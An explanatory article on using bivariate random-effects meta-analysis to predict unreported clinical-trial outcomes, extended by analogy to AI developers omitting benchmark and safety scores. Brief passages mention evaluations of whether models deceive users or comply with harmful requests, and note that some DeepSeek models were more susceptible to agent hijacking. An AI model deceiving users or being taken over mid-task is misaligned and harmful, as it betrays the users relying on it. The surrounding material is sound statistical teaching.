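# Predicting unreported results from correlated ones, in clinical trials and in AI evaluations

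## Missing results in trials and in AI model releases

Clinical trials usually measure several outcomes, such as survival, blood pressure or quality of life, but trialists often publish only some of them. Bivariate random-effects meta-analysis pools two correlated outcomes across many studies and, where a study reports only one, uses the correlation to estimate the other. AI developers similarly publish a new model's scores on some benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and omit others, including safety tests. The same method could in principle estimate the missing scores. How far the estimates can be trusted depends largely on why the results are missing, since trialists and developers both choose what to publish and may leave out results they do not like.

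### A trial and a model release

From 2006 to 2009, the Tele-HF trial enrolled 1,653 patients in the United States who had recently been in hospital with heart failure. Half were assigned to phone an automated system every day with their symptoms and weight, and the other half received usual care. *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reported that 52.3% of the monitored patients and 51.5% of those in usual care died or went back to hospital within 180 days. Staff also interviewed patients about their quality of life at the start, after three months and after six. The 2010 article describes these interviews but gives no results from them, even though the trial's registry record, which trials.co's *Tele-HF* reproduces, lists health status among the planned secondary outcomes.

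Quality of life and readmission tend to go together in heart failure, so to a reader in 2011, the lack of effect on readmission suggested little effect on quality of life. A suspicious reader, assuming that trialists publish good news promptly, would have guessed lower. Jayaram, Khariton and Krumholz (2017), in *Impact of Telemonitoring on Health Status*, found that monitored patients scored 2.5 points better on a heart-failure questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 4.67), a difference they called statistically significant but clinically small. This roughly matched the guess based on readmission and showed that the lower guess was wrong.

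DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published benchmark scores for its V4 Pro model, including one for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score to rule out mistakes in its own set-up, and added tests of its own choosing, such as the hacking exercises in CTF-Archive-Diamond. dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's overall conclusion that V4 lagged the leading US models by about eight months. Anyone with only DeepSeek's published scores would have had to guess the results of the added tests.

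Published results are often even scarcer for safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of 857 Chinese models, though the companies may have run tests privately. An estimate of a missing result is already right or wrong if a company withheld that result, but if nobody ran the test, the estimate is a forecast of what the test would find.

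### Effect estimates, standard errors and random effects

An effect estimate is a trial's figure for how much difference the treatment made. For Tele-HF's main outcome, it is 0.8 percentage points, with treated patients doing worse. A different sample of 1,653 patients would have given a somewhat different estimate by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of such differences. Chaudhry and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of −4.0 to 5.6 points. Such an interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the standard error is the interval's width, 9.6 points, divided by 3.92, or about 2.4 points. A true effect of three points in either direction would be consistent with the data.

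A meta-analysis combines estimates from several studies into a weighted average, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Before Tele-HF came out, Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined trials of telemonitoring this way and estimated that it reduced heart-failure hospitalisations by 21%. Tele-HF was larger than most of the trials in that review and found no reduction. Chance may explain some of the conflict, but the trials also tested different interventions. For example, a small earlier trial by the Tele-HF group relied on one highly skilled nurse, and the readmission rate fell by 44 percentage points. The trials may therefore not all be estimating the same effect.

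A random effect is the term in the model that allows for this. In the notation of Bai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Selection Model for Correcting Outcome Reporting Bias*, cut down to a single outcome, the estimate from study $i$ is

$$y_i = \mu + \tau u_i + s_i \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect over all studies, $s_i$ is the standard error of study $i$, and $u_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The random effect $\tau u_i$ is the difference between the true effect in study $i$ and the average, and $\tau$ is the typical size of that difference. If $\tau$ is zero, all the studies estimate the same effect, and their results differ only because of sampling error.

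The random effect changes the weights, because each study counts in proportion to $1/(s_i^2 + \tau^2)$. If two trials have standard errors of 1 and 2, the first gets 80% of the weight when $\tau = 0$ but 62% when $\tau = 2$, since even a very precise trial then gives only one draw from a spread of true effects. The bivariate model has one copy of the equation for each outcome and links the two through their correlations.

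### From trials to models

*Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) recommends that reviewers arrange trial results in an outcome matrix, with studies as rows and outcomes as columns. Its example is a review of the epilepsy drug topiramate. Eleven trials gave figures for patients whose seizures fell by half, but only six fully reported how many patients became free of seizures. Both figures can be calculated from the same seizure counts, so the missing results almost certainly exist. The AI counterpart is a score matrix, with models as rows and benchmarks as columns, and most of its cells are empty.

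| Clinical trials | AI models |
|---|---|
| Study | Model |
| Outcome | Evaluation or benchmark |
| Effect estimate | Score |
| Standard error, from a limited number of patients | Standard error, from a limited number of test items |
| Trial sponsor and trialists | Developer |
| Outcome matrix | Score matrix |

The analogy between trials and model releases is inexact. A trial's effect estimate compares two randomised groups, whereas a benchmark score measures one model on its own. A column of a score matrix can also mix results obtained in different ways, because labs that report the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*). Trials have a milder form of this problem. Bai and colleagues found that heart-failure trials measured quality of life on different scales, and had to convert the results to a common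 unit before pooling them.

AI evaluations also divide into capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, and propensity evaluations, which test what it tends to do, such as deceive users or comply with harmful requests. The most useful data for estimating a correlation come from a single tester measuring both performance and safety on the same models. CAISI did this for some earlier DeepSeek models, which trailed the best US model on almost every benchmark and were also far more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI system while it carries out a task.

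### Three ways for a result to go missing

Suppose many developers each have two scores for their model, A and B. They all publish A but differ in what they do about B.

Results are **missing completely at random** when the gaps are unrelated to any result, reported or not. If a server failure deletes every tenth B score, the remaining scores are still a fair sample, and the only loss is some precision.

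**Missing at random** is a confusing name for a weaker condition, in which the gaps may depend on the reported data but, given those data, do not depend on the missing value itself. Suppose developers publish B for most models with a high A but for few with a low A. The average of the published B scores is then too high. But among models with the same A, those with and without a published B do not differ systematically, so the relation between A and B in the complete rows also holds in the incomplete ones. Predicting a missing result from a correlated one relies on this shared relation.

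Results are **missing not at random** when the gaps depend on the missing values even after accounting for the reported data. Suppose models that score 80 on A are equally likely to score 50, 60 or 70 on B, and developers publish B only if it is at least 60. The published B scores for those models average 65, so a method that assumes the second condition will predict 65 for each missing score, when the actual score is 50.

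The published table cannot show which condition holds, because it would look the same whether developers had hidden the 50s or an accident had removed a third of the scores and no model had ever scored 50. Evidence has to come from outside the table, ideally from the missing results. Bai and colleagues, who had 45 studies of telemonitoring and telephone support for heart failure, tried to get some of these. Only eight of the studies had published both readmission and quality of life, and 30 had no published quality-of-life result. They wrote to study authors, about half of whom replied, and obtained six of the missing results, all statistically non-significant.

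Bai and colleagues read this as a strong sign of selective reporting. Six results out of 30 are not many, and authors who answer such letters may differ from those who do not. In Tele-HF the late result was significant and favourable. But their broader objection stands. Joint modelling of the two outcomes assumes data are missing at random, and nobody can take that for granted in a field where trialists may have chosen their outcomes based on the results.

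### The average effect and the single missing result

Meta-analysts usually want $\mu$, the average. *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments* (Riley, Jackson and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical case, on whether progesterone receptor status predicts survival in endometrial cancer. Six studies gave results for death from the cancer, and 11 gave results only for survival without progression of the disease. The six alone gave a pooled hazard ratio (a ratio of death rates, where 1 means no difference) of 0.61, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.00. Adding the other 11 through the correlation between the outcomes, about 0.8, changed the ratio to 0.48, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.79. Estimating this average did not require knowing what any one of the 11 would have found for death from the cancer.

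Someone who asks about a withheld evaluation of one particular model needs to estimate that individual result, which is harder than estimating an average. If 100 trials have standard errors of 2 points and their true effects have a standard deviation $\tau$ of 5 points, pooling them gives the average with a standard error of about 0.5 points. The result of one further trial will typically lie 5.4 points from that average. Pooling more trials barely reduces this prediction error, but a correlated result from the same trial can reduce it.

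Selective reporting also causes larger errors in predicting a single model's missing score than in estimating an average. In the earlier example, developers hide every B score of 50. Among models with an A score of 80, the true average B score is 60 and the published average is 65, an error of 5 points. Using the published average to predict a missing B score gives an error of 15 points, because every missing score is 50. The error in the average is smaller because two thirds of the scores are public.

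### How common selective reporting is in trials

Checking whether trialists choose which outcomes to report based on the results requires a list of what they planned to measure. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials, taken from the files of ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, with the articles that followed. In the median trial, 50% of the efficacy outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes lacked the figures needed for a meta-analysis. These include outcomes reported with only a P value, or with an effect but no measure of its precision, as well as those left out altogether. Crossover trials, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, raise the medians because their articles often omit the paired data. In ordinary parallel-group trials, the medians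 were 38% and 50%.

Incomplete reporting need not be selective, so Chan and colleagues also checked whether statistically significant outcomes were more likely to be fully reported. Their odds of full reporting were higher by a factor of 2.4 for efficacy (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0) and 4.7 for harm (1.8 to 12.0). In the paper's example, an odds ratio of 2.4 corresponds to full reporting of 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of non-significant ones. If the 50% stayed the same, an odds ratio of 4.7 would raise the 71% to 82%, though the 4.7 estimate is based on only 18 trials. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* reports lower odds ratios of 2.0 for efficacy and 1.9 for harm.

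A statistically significant result can be unfavourable to a treatment, as when it shows harm, and significant harms were more likely to be fully reported than nonsignificant ones. The odds ratios are therefore good evidence that results influence reporting, but weaker evidence that trialists hide unfavourable results. Chan and colleagues also found that the bias varied widely between trials, and they warn against using the pooled odds ratio to predict it for a given study. Of the 49 trialists who responded when asked about unreported outcomes, 42 at first denied having any, but all 42 had some.

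The other often-cited figure, 34% of reviews, comes from Kirkham, Dwan and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials*. They took 283 new Cochrane reviews, chose one primary outcome for each, and looked for trials that failed to report it fully. Of the 2,486 trials they could assess, 712 had such a gap. They graded each gap on a nine-point scale according to whether the trialists had probably measured and analysed the outcome, then left it out because the result was not significant. They rated 359 of the gaps, about half, as highly suspect. These suspect trials were 14% of all the trials assessed, but 96 reviews (34%) contained at least one.

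The gaps are more widespread for harms. The 2018 article by Kirkham and colleagues cites a follow-up study in which 252 of 322 reviews lacked data on their main harm outcome from at least one eligible trial, for whatever reason.

In the 2010 study, Kirkham and colleagues contacted trialists whose articles left unclear what they had measured or analysed, and compared 62 of the replies with their own grades. By the trialists' account, eight had left out a result because of what it was. The researchers had suspected seven of those eight, but they had also suspected 11 trialists who gave an innocent explanation, so the replies confirmed only seven of 18 suspicions. Trialists may be reluctant to admit to selective reporting, so the true share could well be higher.

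## The bivariate model and the formula for a missing result

Some decisions depend on a single missing result. In 2007 NICE, which advises the health service in England on what treatments to fund, assessed docetaxel for advanced prostate cancer. The main trial, TAX 327, had 1,006 patients and reported a hazard ratio for death of 0.76 compared with an older drug, mitoxantrone. It did not report the effect on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies, so the economic model for the assessment had no separate stage for cancer that had progressed. Tan, Abrams and Bujkiewicz (2017), in *Bayesian multi-parameter evidence synthesis to inform decision-making*, fitted a bivariate random-effects meta-analysis to TAX 327 and three smaller trials that reported both outcomes. They predicted a hazard ratio of 0.618 for progression-free survival in TAX 327, with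 a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.383 to 0.941. They used this figure to add the missing stage, which lowered the estimated cost of an extra year in full health from about £30,000 to £22,000.

### Two levels and two correlations

The model has two levels. Riley, Abrams and colleagues (2007), in *Bivariate random-effects meta-analysis and the estimation of between-study correlation*, set it out in roughly the following form. Study $i$ has two true effects, $\theta_{i1}$ and $\theta_{i2}$, one for each outcome. Its published estimates, $Y_{i1}$ and $Y_{i2}$, differ from these because of sampling error:

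$$\begin{pmatrix} Y_{i1}\\ Y_{i2}\end{pmatrix} \sim N\left(\begin{pmatrix}\theta_{i1}\\ \theta_{i2}\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix} s_{i1}^2 & \rho_{Wi}\,s_{i1}s_{i2}\\ \rho_{Wi}\,s_{i1}s_{i2} & s_{i2}^2\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

The matrix has the squared standard errors on its diagonal. The off-diagonal entry is the covariance of the two sampling errors, which equals their correlation $\rho_{Wi}$, called the within-study correlation, multiplied by both standard errors.

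At the second level, the true effects vary from study to study around the averages $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which take the place of $\mu$ in the equation for a single outcome:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \theta_{i1}\\ \theta_{i2}\end{pmatrix} \sim N\left(\begin{pmatrix}\beta_1\\ \beta_2\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix} \tau_1^2 & \rho\,\tau_1\tau_2\\ \rho\,\tau_1\tau_2 & \tau_2^2\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the standard deviations of the true effects, and $\rho$ is the between-study correlation.

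The within-study and between-study correlations have different causes, and one can be zero when the other is not. Riley and colleagues describe ten studies of telomerase, a marker for bladder cancer. Each study estimated the test's sensitivity from people who had the cancer and its specificity from people who did not. No patient contributed to both estimates, so their sampling errors are unrelated and the within-study correlation is zero. But a study with a lower threshold for a positive result will detect more cancers and produce more false positives, so the true sensitivity and specificity tend to move in opposite directions across studies.

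In a treatment trial, the same patients usually supply both estimates, and the within-study correlation can be large or small. *A New Frequentist Implementation of the Daniels and Hughes Bivariate Meta‐Analysis Model* (Jackson, Sweeting and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.513 for progression-free and overall survival, taken from one colorectal cancer trial. In 15 HIV trials that Riley and colleagues reanalysed, the within-study correlation between the effect on immune cell counts and the effect on AIDS or death ranged from −0.22 to 0.17.

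### Deriving the prediction

Suppose a trial reports $Y_1$ but not $Y_2$, and we want to predict its true second effect, $\theta_2$. We drop the subscript $i$ because only one trial is involved. To make the prediction, we need the variance of $Y_1$ and its covariance with $\theta_2$.

The published estimate is the true first effect plus a sampling error, $Y_1 = \theta_1 + e_1$. The two parts are independent, so their variances add:

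$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_1) = \tau_1^2 + s_1^2$$

The sampling error $e_1$ depends on which patients happened to join the trial and which treatment they happened to get. It has no connection with the true second effect. Any covariance between $Y_1$ and $\theta_2$ must therefore come from $\theta_1$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, \theta_2) = \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \rho\,\tau_1\tau_2$$

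The last step is a standard property of the normal distribution. If two quantities are jointly normal and one of them is known, the expected value of the other lies on a straight line through the two means. The slope of the line is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. Knowing it also reduces the variance of the other quantity, by the squared covariance divided by that same variance. Hence

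$$E(\theta_2 \mid Y_1) = \beta_2 + \frac{\rho\,\tau_1\tau_2}{\tau_1^2 + s_1^2}\,(Y_1 - \beta_1)$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta_2 \mid Y_1) = \tau_2^2 - \frac{(\rho\,\tau_1\tau_2)^2}{\tau_1^2 + s_1^2}$$

The prediction starts at the average second effect, $\beta_2$, and moves from there in proportion to how far the first result was from the average first effect. If the correlation is zero, the prediction stays at $\beta_2$.

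The standard error $s_1$ appears only in the denominator, so a less precise first result gives a smaller slope. The reason is easier to see if the slope is split into two factors:

$$\frac{\rho\,\tau_1\tau_2}{\tau_1^2 + s_1^2} = \frac{\rho\,\tau_2}{\tau_1}\times\frac{\tau_1^2}{\tau_1^2 + s_1^2}$$

The first factor is the slope of the line relating the true second effect to the true first effect. The second is the share of the variance in $Y_1$ that comes from real differences between trials. When that share is 80%, a trial whose first result is 0.30 below average probably has a true first effect only 0.24 below average, with the other 0.06 due to chance. Chance error in the first estimate doesn't affect the true second effect, so the slope should be applied only to the 0.24.

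The general version of the formula covers any mixture of reported and missing outcomes. If $\Sigma$ is the within-study matrix and $T$ the between-study one, the expected true effects are $\beta + T(\Sigma + T)^{-1}(Y - \beta)$. Jackson, Riley and White (2011), in *Multivariate meta-analysis*, handle a missing estimate by entering an arbitrary value with a huge variance and a within-study correlation of zero. The general formula then reduces to the one above. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) prints the matrices in the wrong order, as $(\Sigma + T)^{-1}T$. Code that follows the printed version would return $\beta_2$ for a missing second outcome, whatever the first result was.

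### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a set of past trials measured two outcomes, both as log hazard ratios, where 0 means no effect and negative values favour the treatment. The average effects are $\beta_1 = -0.20$ and $\beta_2 = -0.10$ (hazard ratios of about 0.82 and 0.90). The true effects have standard deviations $\tau_1 = 0.20$ and $\tau_2 = 0.15$ and a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$. A new trial reports a strong first effect, $Y_1 = -0.50$, with a standard error of $s_1 = 0.10$, but does not report the second outcome.

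The covariance is 0.8 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.024, and the variance of $Y_1$ is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The slope is therefore 0.024 / 0.05 = 0.48. The first result lies 0.30 below its average, so the predicted second effect is

$$-0.10 + 0.48 \times (-0.30) = -0.244$$

The variance of the prediction is 0.0225 − 0.024² / 0.05 = 0.01098, so the standard deviation is 0.105. The 95% interval runs from about −0.45 to −0.04, which corresponds to hazard ratios from 0.64 to 0.96. Without the first result, the best guess would have been −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the interval would have included both a clear benefit and a clear harm.

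A correlation of 0.8 sounds high, yet it reduced the standard deviation by only 30%. More precise data on the first outcome would not have helped much, as the calculation shows when it is repeated for other values of $s_1$:

| Standard error of the first result | Slope | Predicted second effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sampling error) | 0.60 | −0.280 | 0.090 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | −0.244 | 0.105 |
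| 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.155 | 0.134 |

Even an infinitely large trial would leave a standard deviation of 0.09, because trials with the same true first effect still differ in their true second effects. Halving the original standard deviation of 0.15 would require a correlation of at least 0.87, even if the first outcome were measured perfectly.

### Predicting the estimate the trial would have reported

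A doctor choosing a treatment cares about the true effect, $\theta_2$. The withheld result, $Y_2$, is an estimate of that effect with its own sampling error. Someone who wants to know what figure the trialists left out, or to check a prediction against a figure that comes out later, needs to predict $Y_2$ rather than $\theta_2$.

The variance of $Y_2$ is larger than that of $\theta_2$ by $s_2^2$. Its covariance with $Y_1$ also has an extra part, because the two sampling errors may be correlated:

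$$E(Y_2 \mid Y_1) = \beta_2 + \frac{\rho\,\tau_1\tau_2 + \rho_W s_1 s_2}{\tau_1^2 + s_1^2}\,(Y_1 - \beta_1)$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_2 \mid Y_1) = \tau_2^2 + s_2^2 - \frac{(\rho\,\tau_1\tau_2 + \rho_W s_1 s_2)^2}{\tau_1^2 + s_1^2}$$

In *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis*, Burgwinkel, Fontana and Held (2026) add the two covariances in this way when they fill in unreported trial results.

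Suppose, in the example, that the missing estimate would have had a standard error of 0.12 and that the within-study correlation is 0.5. The covariance then rises from 0.024 to 0.030 and the slope from 0.48 to 0.60. The prediction becomes −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.137 and a 95% interval from about −0.55 to −0.01.

The predicted estimate is more favourable than the predicted true effect because the two estimates share some of their chance error. If slightly healthier patients were assigned to the treatment group by chance, both outcomes will look better than they should. A first result as good as −0.50 suggests that this trial benefited from chance, and the unreported estimate probably did too. Chance does not affect the true second effect, so the formula for predicting it does not include the within-study correlation.

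Jackson and colleagues (2025) call the slope between the true effects, $\rho\tau_2/\tau_1$, the between-study gradient, and the slope between the sampling errors, $\rho_W s_2/s_1$, the within-study gradient. The slope for predicting $Y_2$ is an average of the two, weighted by $\tau_1^2$ and $s_1^2$. Both gradients happen to be 0.60 in the example, so their average is also 0.60. With no within-study correlation, the within-study gradient would be zero, and the prediction would go back to −0.244 with a standard deviation of 0.159.

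When Bujkiewicz and colleagues compare predictions with published results, they predict the true effect and then add $s_2^2$ to its variance. This shortcut is exact only when the within-study correlation is zero. In the example, it would give −0.244 and 0.159 instead of −0.28 and 0.137. It probably caused little error in their main data set, on multiple sclerosis, where the average within-study correlation was close to zero.

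Trial reports rarely state the within-study correlation (De Santis and Guolo, 2026, *Dealing with partial missing correlations in multivariate and surrogate meta-analyses*). The within-study correlation in the trial with the missing result does not matter for predicting that trial's true effect, but the correlations in the other trials do, because they affect the estimate of $\rho$.

### Regression, meta-regression and the Daniels–Hughes model

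Much of the work on predicting one treatment effect from another comes from research on surrogate endpoints, outcomes such as tumour growth that trialists can measure earlier or more easily than the outcome they care about. Researchers in that field have often used simpler methods than the bivariate model. The methods differ mainly in which sources of uncertainty they include.

**Simple regression** fits a straight line to the published pairs of estimates. It treats the first estimate as exact and does not separate sampling error in the second from real differences between trials. It can still work well if all the trials are about equally precise. Suppose every past trial in the example had a standard error of 0.10 on the first outcome and no within-study correlation. Noise in the first estimates would flatten the fitted line to a slope of about 0.48, which is the right slope for a new trial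 of the same precision. For a small trial with a standard error of 0.30, the right slope is 0.18, but the regression would still use 0.48. It would predict −0.244, while the bivariate model predicts −0.155.

**Meta-regression** gives more weight to trials with a smaller standard error for the second estimate. In the fixed-effect version, the true second effects all lie exactly on the regression line, so the interval for a predicted true effect reflects only uncertainty about where the line is. The random-effects version lets the true effects scatter around the line. Both versions treat the first estimate as exact.

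**The Daniels–Hughes model**, which Daniels and Hughes proposed in 1997, includes the sampling error in both estimates and has a line between the true effects:

$$\theta_2 \mid \theta_1 \sim N(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1\theta_1,\ \psi^2)$$

The bivariate model implies a line of the same form, with $\lambda_1 = \rho\tau_2/\tau_1$ and $\psi^2 = \tau_2^2(1-\rho^2)$. But it also gives the first true effects a normal distribution across trials, while Daniels and Hughes treat each one as a separate unknown. Their model therefore makes no allowance for an extreme first result being partly luck. With the example's parameters, it predicts −0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.108, close to the bivariate model's −0.244 and 0.105. For the small trial with a standard error of 0.30, it still predicts −0.28, but the standard deviation rises to 0.20, which is worse than the 0.15 from ignoring the first outcome.

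| Method | Sampling error in the first estimate | Scatter of true effects around the line | Distribution of first true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | Ignored | Mixed with sampling error | None |
| Fixed-effect meta-regression | Ignored | Ignored | None |
| Random-effects meta-regression | Ignored | Included | None |
| Daniels–Hughes | Included | Included | None |
| Bivariate | Included | Included | Normal, shared by all trials |

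Bujkiewicz and colleagues compared the last four methods on 25 trials in multiple sclerosis, predicting each treatment's effect on disability from its effect on relapses. The point predictions were about equally accurate, but the intervals for the true effects were almost twice as wide with random-effects meta-regression as with fixed-effect meta-regression, 2.44 times as wide with the Daniels–Hughes model, and 2.95 times as wide with their preferred version of the bivariate model. In a second data set, on gastric cancer, the bivariate intervals were narrower than the Daniels–Hughes ones. With the same known parameters, the bivariate interval can never be wider than the Daniels–Hughes one, so its extra width in multiple sclerosis must come from how the parameters were estimated.

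Fixed-effect meta-regression gives intervals that are too narrow because it leaves out real uncertainty. Choosing between the two fuller models is harder. The bivariate model makes better use of an imprecise first result, provided the new trial resembles the old ones.

### The assumptions behind the formula

**Normality.** The model assumes that both the sampling errors and the true effects are normally distributed. This is usually reasonable for the sampling errors if the trials are large. Jackson and colleagues (2011) regard it as harder to justify for the true effects, where it implies that the relation between the outcomes is a straight line, that the scatter around the line is constant, and that extreme effects are rare and equally likely in both directions. They worry about this more when many results are missing, because the model then relies on the assumed relation to fill the gaps.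 One outlying trial can also distort the conclusions about both outcomes. Bujkiewicz and colleagues replaced the normal distribution of true effects with one that allows more extreme values, and their predictions in both diseases hardly changed.

**Exchangeable studies.** The formula treats the new trial's true effects as another draw from the distribution that produced the old ones. This assumes that nothing known about the trial in advance, such as its drug or patients, gives a reason to expect a different result. Bujkiewicz, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation*, point out that analysts often pool trials of many treatments, even though the relation between the outcomes may vary by treatment. Their model gives each treatment comparison a separate distribution.

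This objection applies to the docetaxel prediction. TAX 327 compared docetaxel with mitoxantrone, whereas the other three trials compared mitoxantrone plus a steroid with a steroid alone. Pooling those three trials gives a hazard ratio of 0.619 for progression-free survival, almost the same as the 0.618 that Tan and colleagues predicted for TAX 327. The prediction may therefore depend more on those three trials than on the survival result for docetaxel. However, Tan and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate trial of docetaxel combined with another drug, which supports the prediction.

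In their 2015 article, Bujkiewicz and colleagues also simulated new trials whose first effects lay up to five standard deviations from those of the past trials. As the distance grew, the bivariate model's intervals contained the true second effect less often. The Daniels–Hughes model, which does not require the first effects to be exchangeable, was less affected.

**Missing at random.** The formula needs this condition too, so if trialists hide poor results, its predictions will tend to be too optimistic.

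The formula treats the averages, standard deviations, correlations and standard errors as known. In practice, the standard error $s_2$ is usually missing along with the result $Y_2$. Burgwinkel and colleagues estimate $s_2$ from the trial's number of patients. They divide the total precision, $1/s^2$, of the trials that reported the outcome by those trials' total number of patients. If this comes to 0.1 per patient, a trial of 700 patients would have a precision of 70 and a standard error of $1/\sqrt{70}$, or about 0.12.

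They also add the uncertainty in the two averages to the variance of the prediction. This correction may be small. If the averages in the example had standard errors of 0.05 and 0.04 and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the standard deviation of the predicted true effect would rise from 0.105 to 0.108. An error in $\rho$ can matter much more. If the true correlation were 0.4 rather than 0.8, the predicted effect would be −0.172 instead of −0.244, with a standard deviation of 0.140, which is hardly better than with no first result.

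## Estimating the correlation and testing the predictions

The worked example took both correlations as known. In practice, an analyst has to find the within-study correlation outside the trial reports, and can estimate the between-study correlation only from trials that reported both outcomes. There may be very few of these, and the docetaxel prediction had only three. Researchers who study surrogate endpoints check such predictions by hiding a published result and seeing whether the model can recover it.

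### Finding the within-study correlation

The best source for estimating the within-study correlation is data on individual participants. With this data, an analyst can use bootstrapping, which involves drawing a random sample of patients from each group of the trial, with replacement, calculating both treatment effects, and repeating this many times. The analyst then calculates the correlation between the two effects across the repetitions. *Multivariate meta-analysis using individual participant data* applies this method to ten trials of treatments for high blood pressure. Using the resulting within-study correlations, it estimates a between-study correlation of 0.78 between the effects on systolic and diastolic pressure.

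Published tables are sometimes enough to estimate the correlation. *Multivariate meta-analysis of prognostic factor studies with multiple cut-points* describes how to rebuild individual records from tables of patients and events when the effects are simple odds ratios. This is unlikely to work for hazard ratios or for odds ratios adjusted for other variables.

*Estimating within-study covariances in multivariate meta-analysis with multiple outcomes* (Wei and Higgins, 2012) derives formulas for these covariances from the correlation between the outcomes in individual patients. Outside sources are more likely to give this correlation than the one between two treatment effects. If both outcomes are continuous, every patient has both measurements, and each outcome varies equally in both groups, the within-study correlation equals the patient-level one. Missing measurements can lower it. Suppose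 the patient-level correlation is 0.6 and each outcome is measured in 80 of the 100 patients in each group. If the same 80 patients have both measurements, the within-study correlation is still 0.6. If measurements of the two outcomes are missing independently, about 64 patients in each group have both, and the correlation falls to 0.6 × 64/80 = 0.48.

When one event includes the other, as "death or disability" includes death, the event counts determine the within-study correlation, so no outside figure is needed. For example, if 20% of patients in each group die and 50% die or become disabled, the correlation between the two log odds ratios is 0.5.

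Failing all this, the analyst has to assume a value, perhaps from a similar trial, and then try others. The assumed value matters because it affects the estimate of $\rho$. Suppose the past trials in the worked example all had standard errors of 0.10 and 0.12 and a true within-study correlation of 0.5. Across a large number of such trials, the published estimates would have a covariance of 0.030, of which 0.024 comes from the true effects and 0.006 from shared sampling error. The analyst sees only the total and has to subtract the sampling part:

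| Assumed within-study correlation | Resulting estimate of $\rho$ | Predicted second effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.280 | 0.067 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.262 | 0.089 |
| 0.50 (correct) | 0.8 | −0.244 | 0.105 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | −0.226 | 0.117 |

Assuming zero correlation between the chance errors may look cautious, but it gives the most confident prediction here because the model then treats shared chance error as evidence of a relation between the true effects.

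The problem is smaller when trials are precise relative to the real differences between them. In their 2015 article on surrogate endpoints, Bujkiewicz and colleagues tried within-study correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and got very similar predictions each time. In their multiple sclerosis data, the true effects on relapse had a standard deviation of about 0.36 on the log scale, while a trial of average precision had a standard error of about 0.09, so shared sampling error could account for little of the covariance.

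Some methods do not need the within-study correlation. *Multivariate meta-analysis of critical care meta-analyses* (Moran, 2021) uses a model with one overall correlation that combines the within-study and between-study correlations. This model can predict an unreported estimate, but it cannot separate the true effect from the chance error that the two estimates share. *Inference for correlated effect sizes using multiple univariate meta-analyses* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2015) analyses each outcome separately and allows for the correlation only afterwards, so it does not use one outcome to fill gaps in the other.

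### Why the between-study correlation often comes out as −1 or +1

Nobody observes the true effects, so the model estimates their correlation by removing sampling error from the published estimates. Suppose the estimates for two outcomes have variances of 0.05 and 0.04 across trials and a covariance of 0.024, which gives a correlation of 0.54. If sampling error accounts for 0.03 of the first variance and 0.02 of the second, and the within-study correlation is zero, then each set of true effects has a variance of 0.02, but their covariance is still 0.024. The implied correlation is 0.024/0.02 = 1.2, which is impossible. Software that restricts the correlation to its valid range will report +1.

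Riley and colleagues estimated the correlation at −1 in both of their examples, the ten telomerase studies and the 15 HIV trials with CD4 (immune cell) counts. When they stopped restricting the estimates to between −1 and 1, they got −1.12 and −1.07. For telomerase, the likelihood, which measures how well each possible correlation fits the data, rose only gradually towards −1. The data therefore provided little information about the correlation, and −0.7 might have fitted nearly as well as −1.

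They then simulated 1,000 meta-analyses with known correlations for each scenario. In the scenarios below, the sampling variances were similar to the variances of the true effects, and the within-study correlation was zero.

| Studies with both outcomes | Studies with the first outcome only | True correlation | Estimates of −1 | Estimates of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 29.6% | 29.0% |
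| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 10.3% | 60.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 10.1% | 60.2% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.8 | 0% | 25.2% |
| 25 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 35.6% |

With five complete studies, most estimates of the correlation were at one extreme or the other, even when the outcomes were unrelated. Adding five studies that reported only the first outcome made almost no difference. So a table with many rows may contain very little information about the correlation if few of them are complete.

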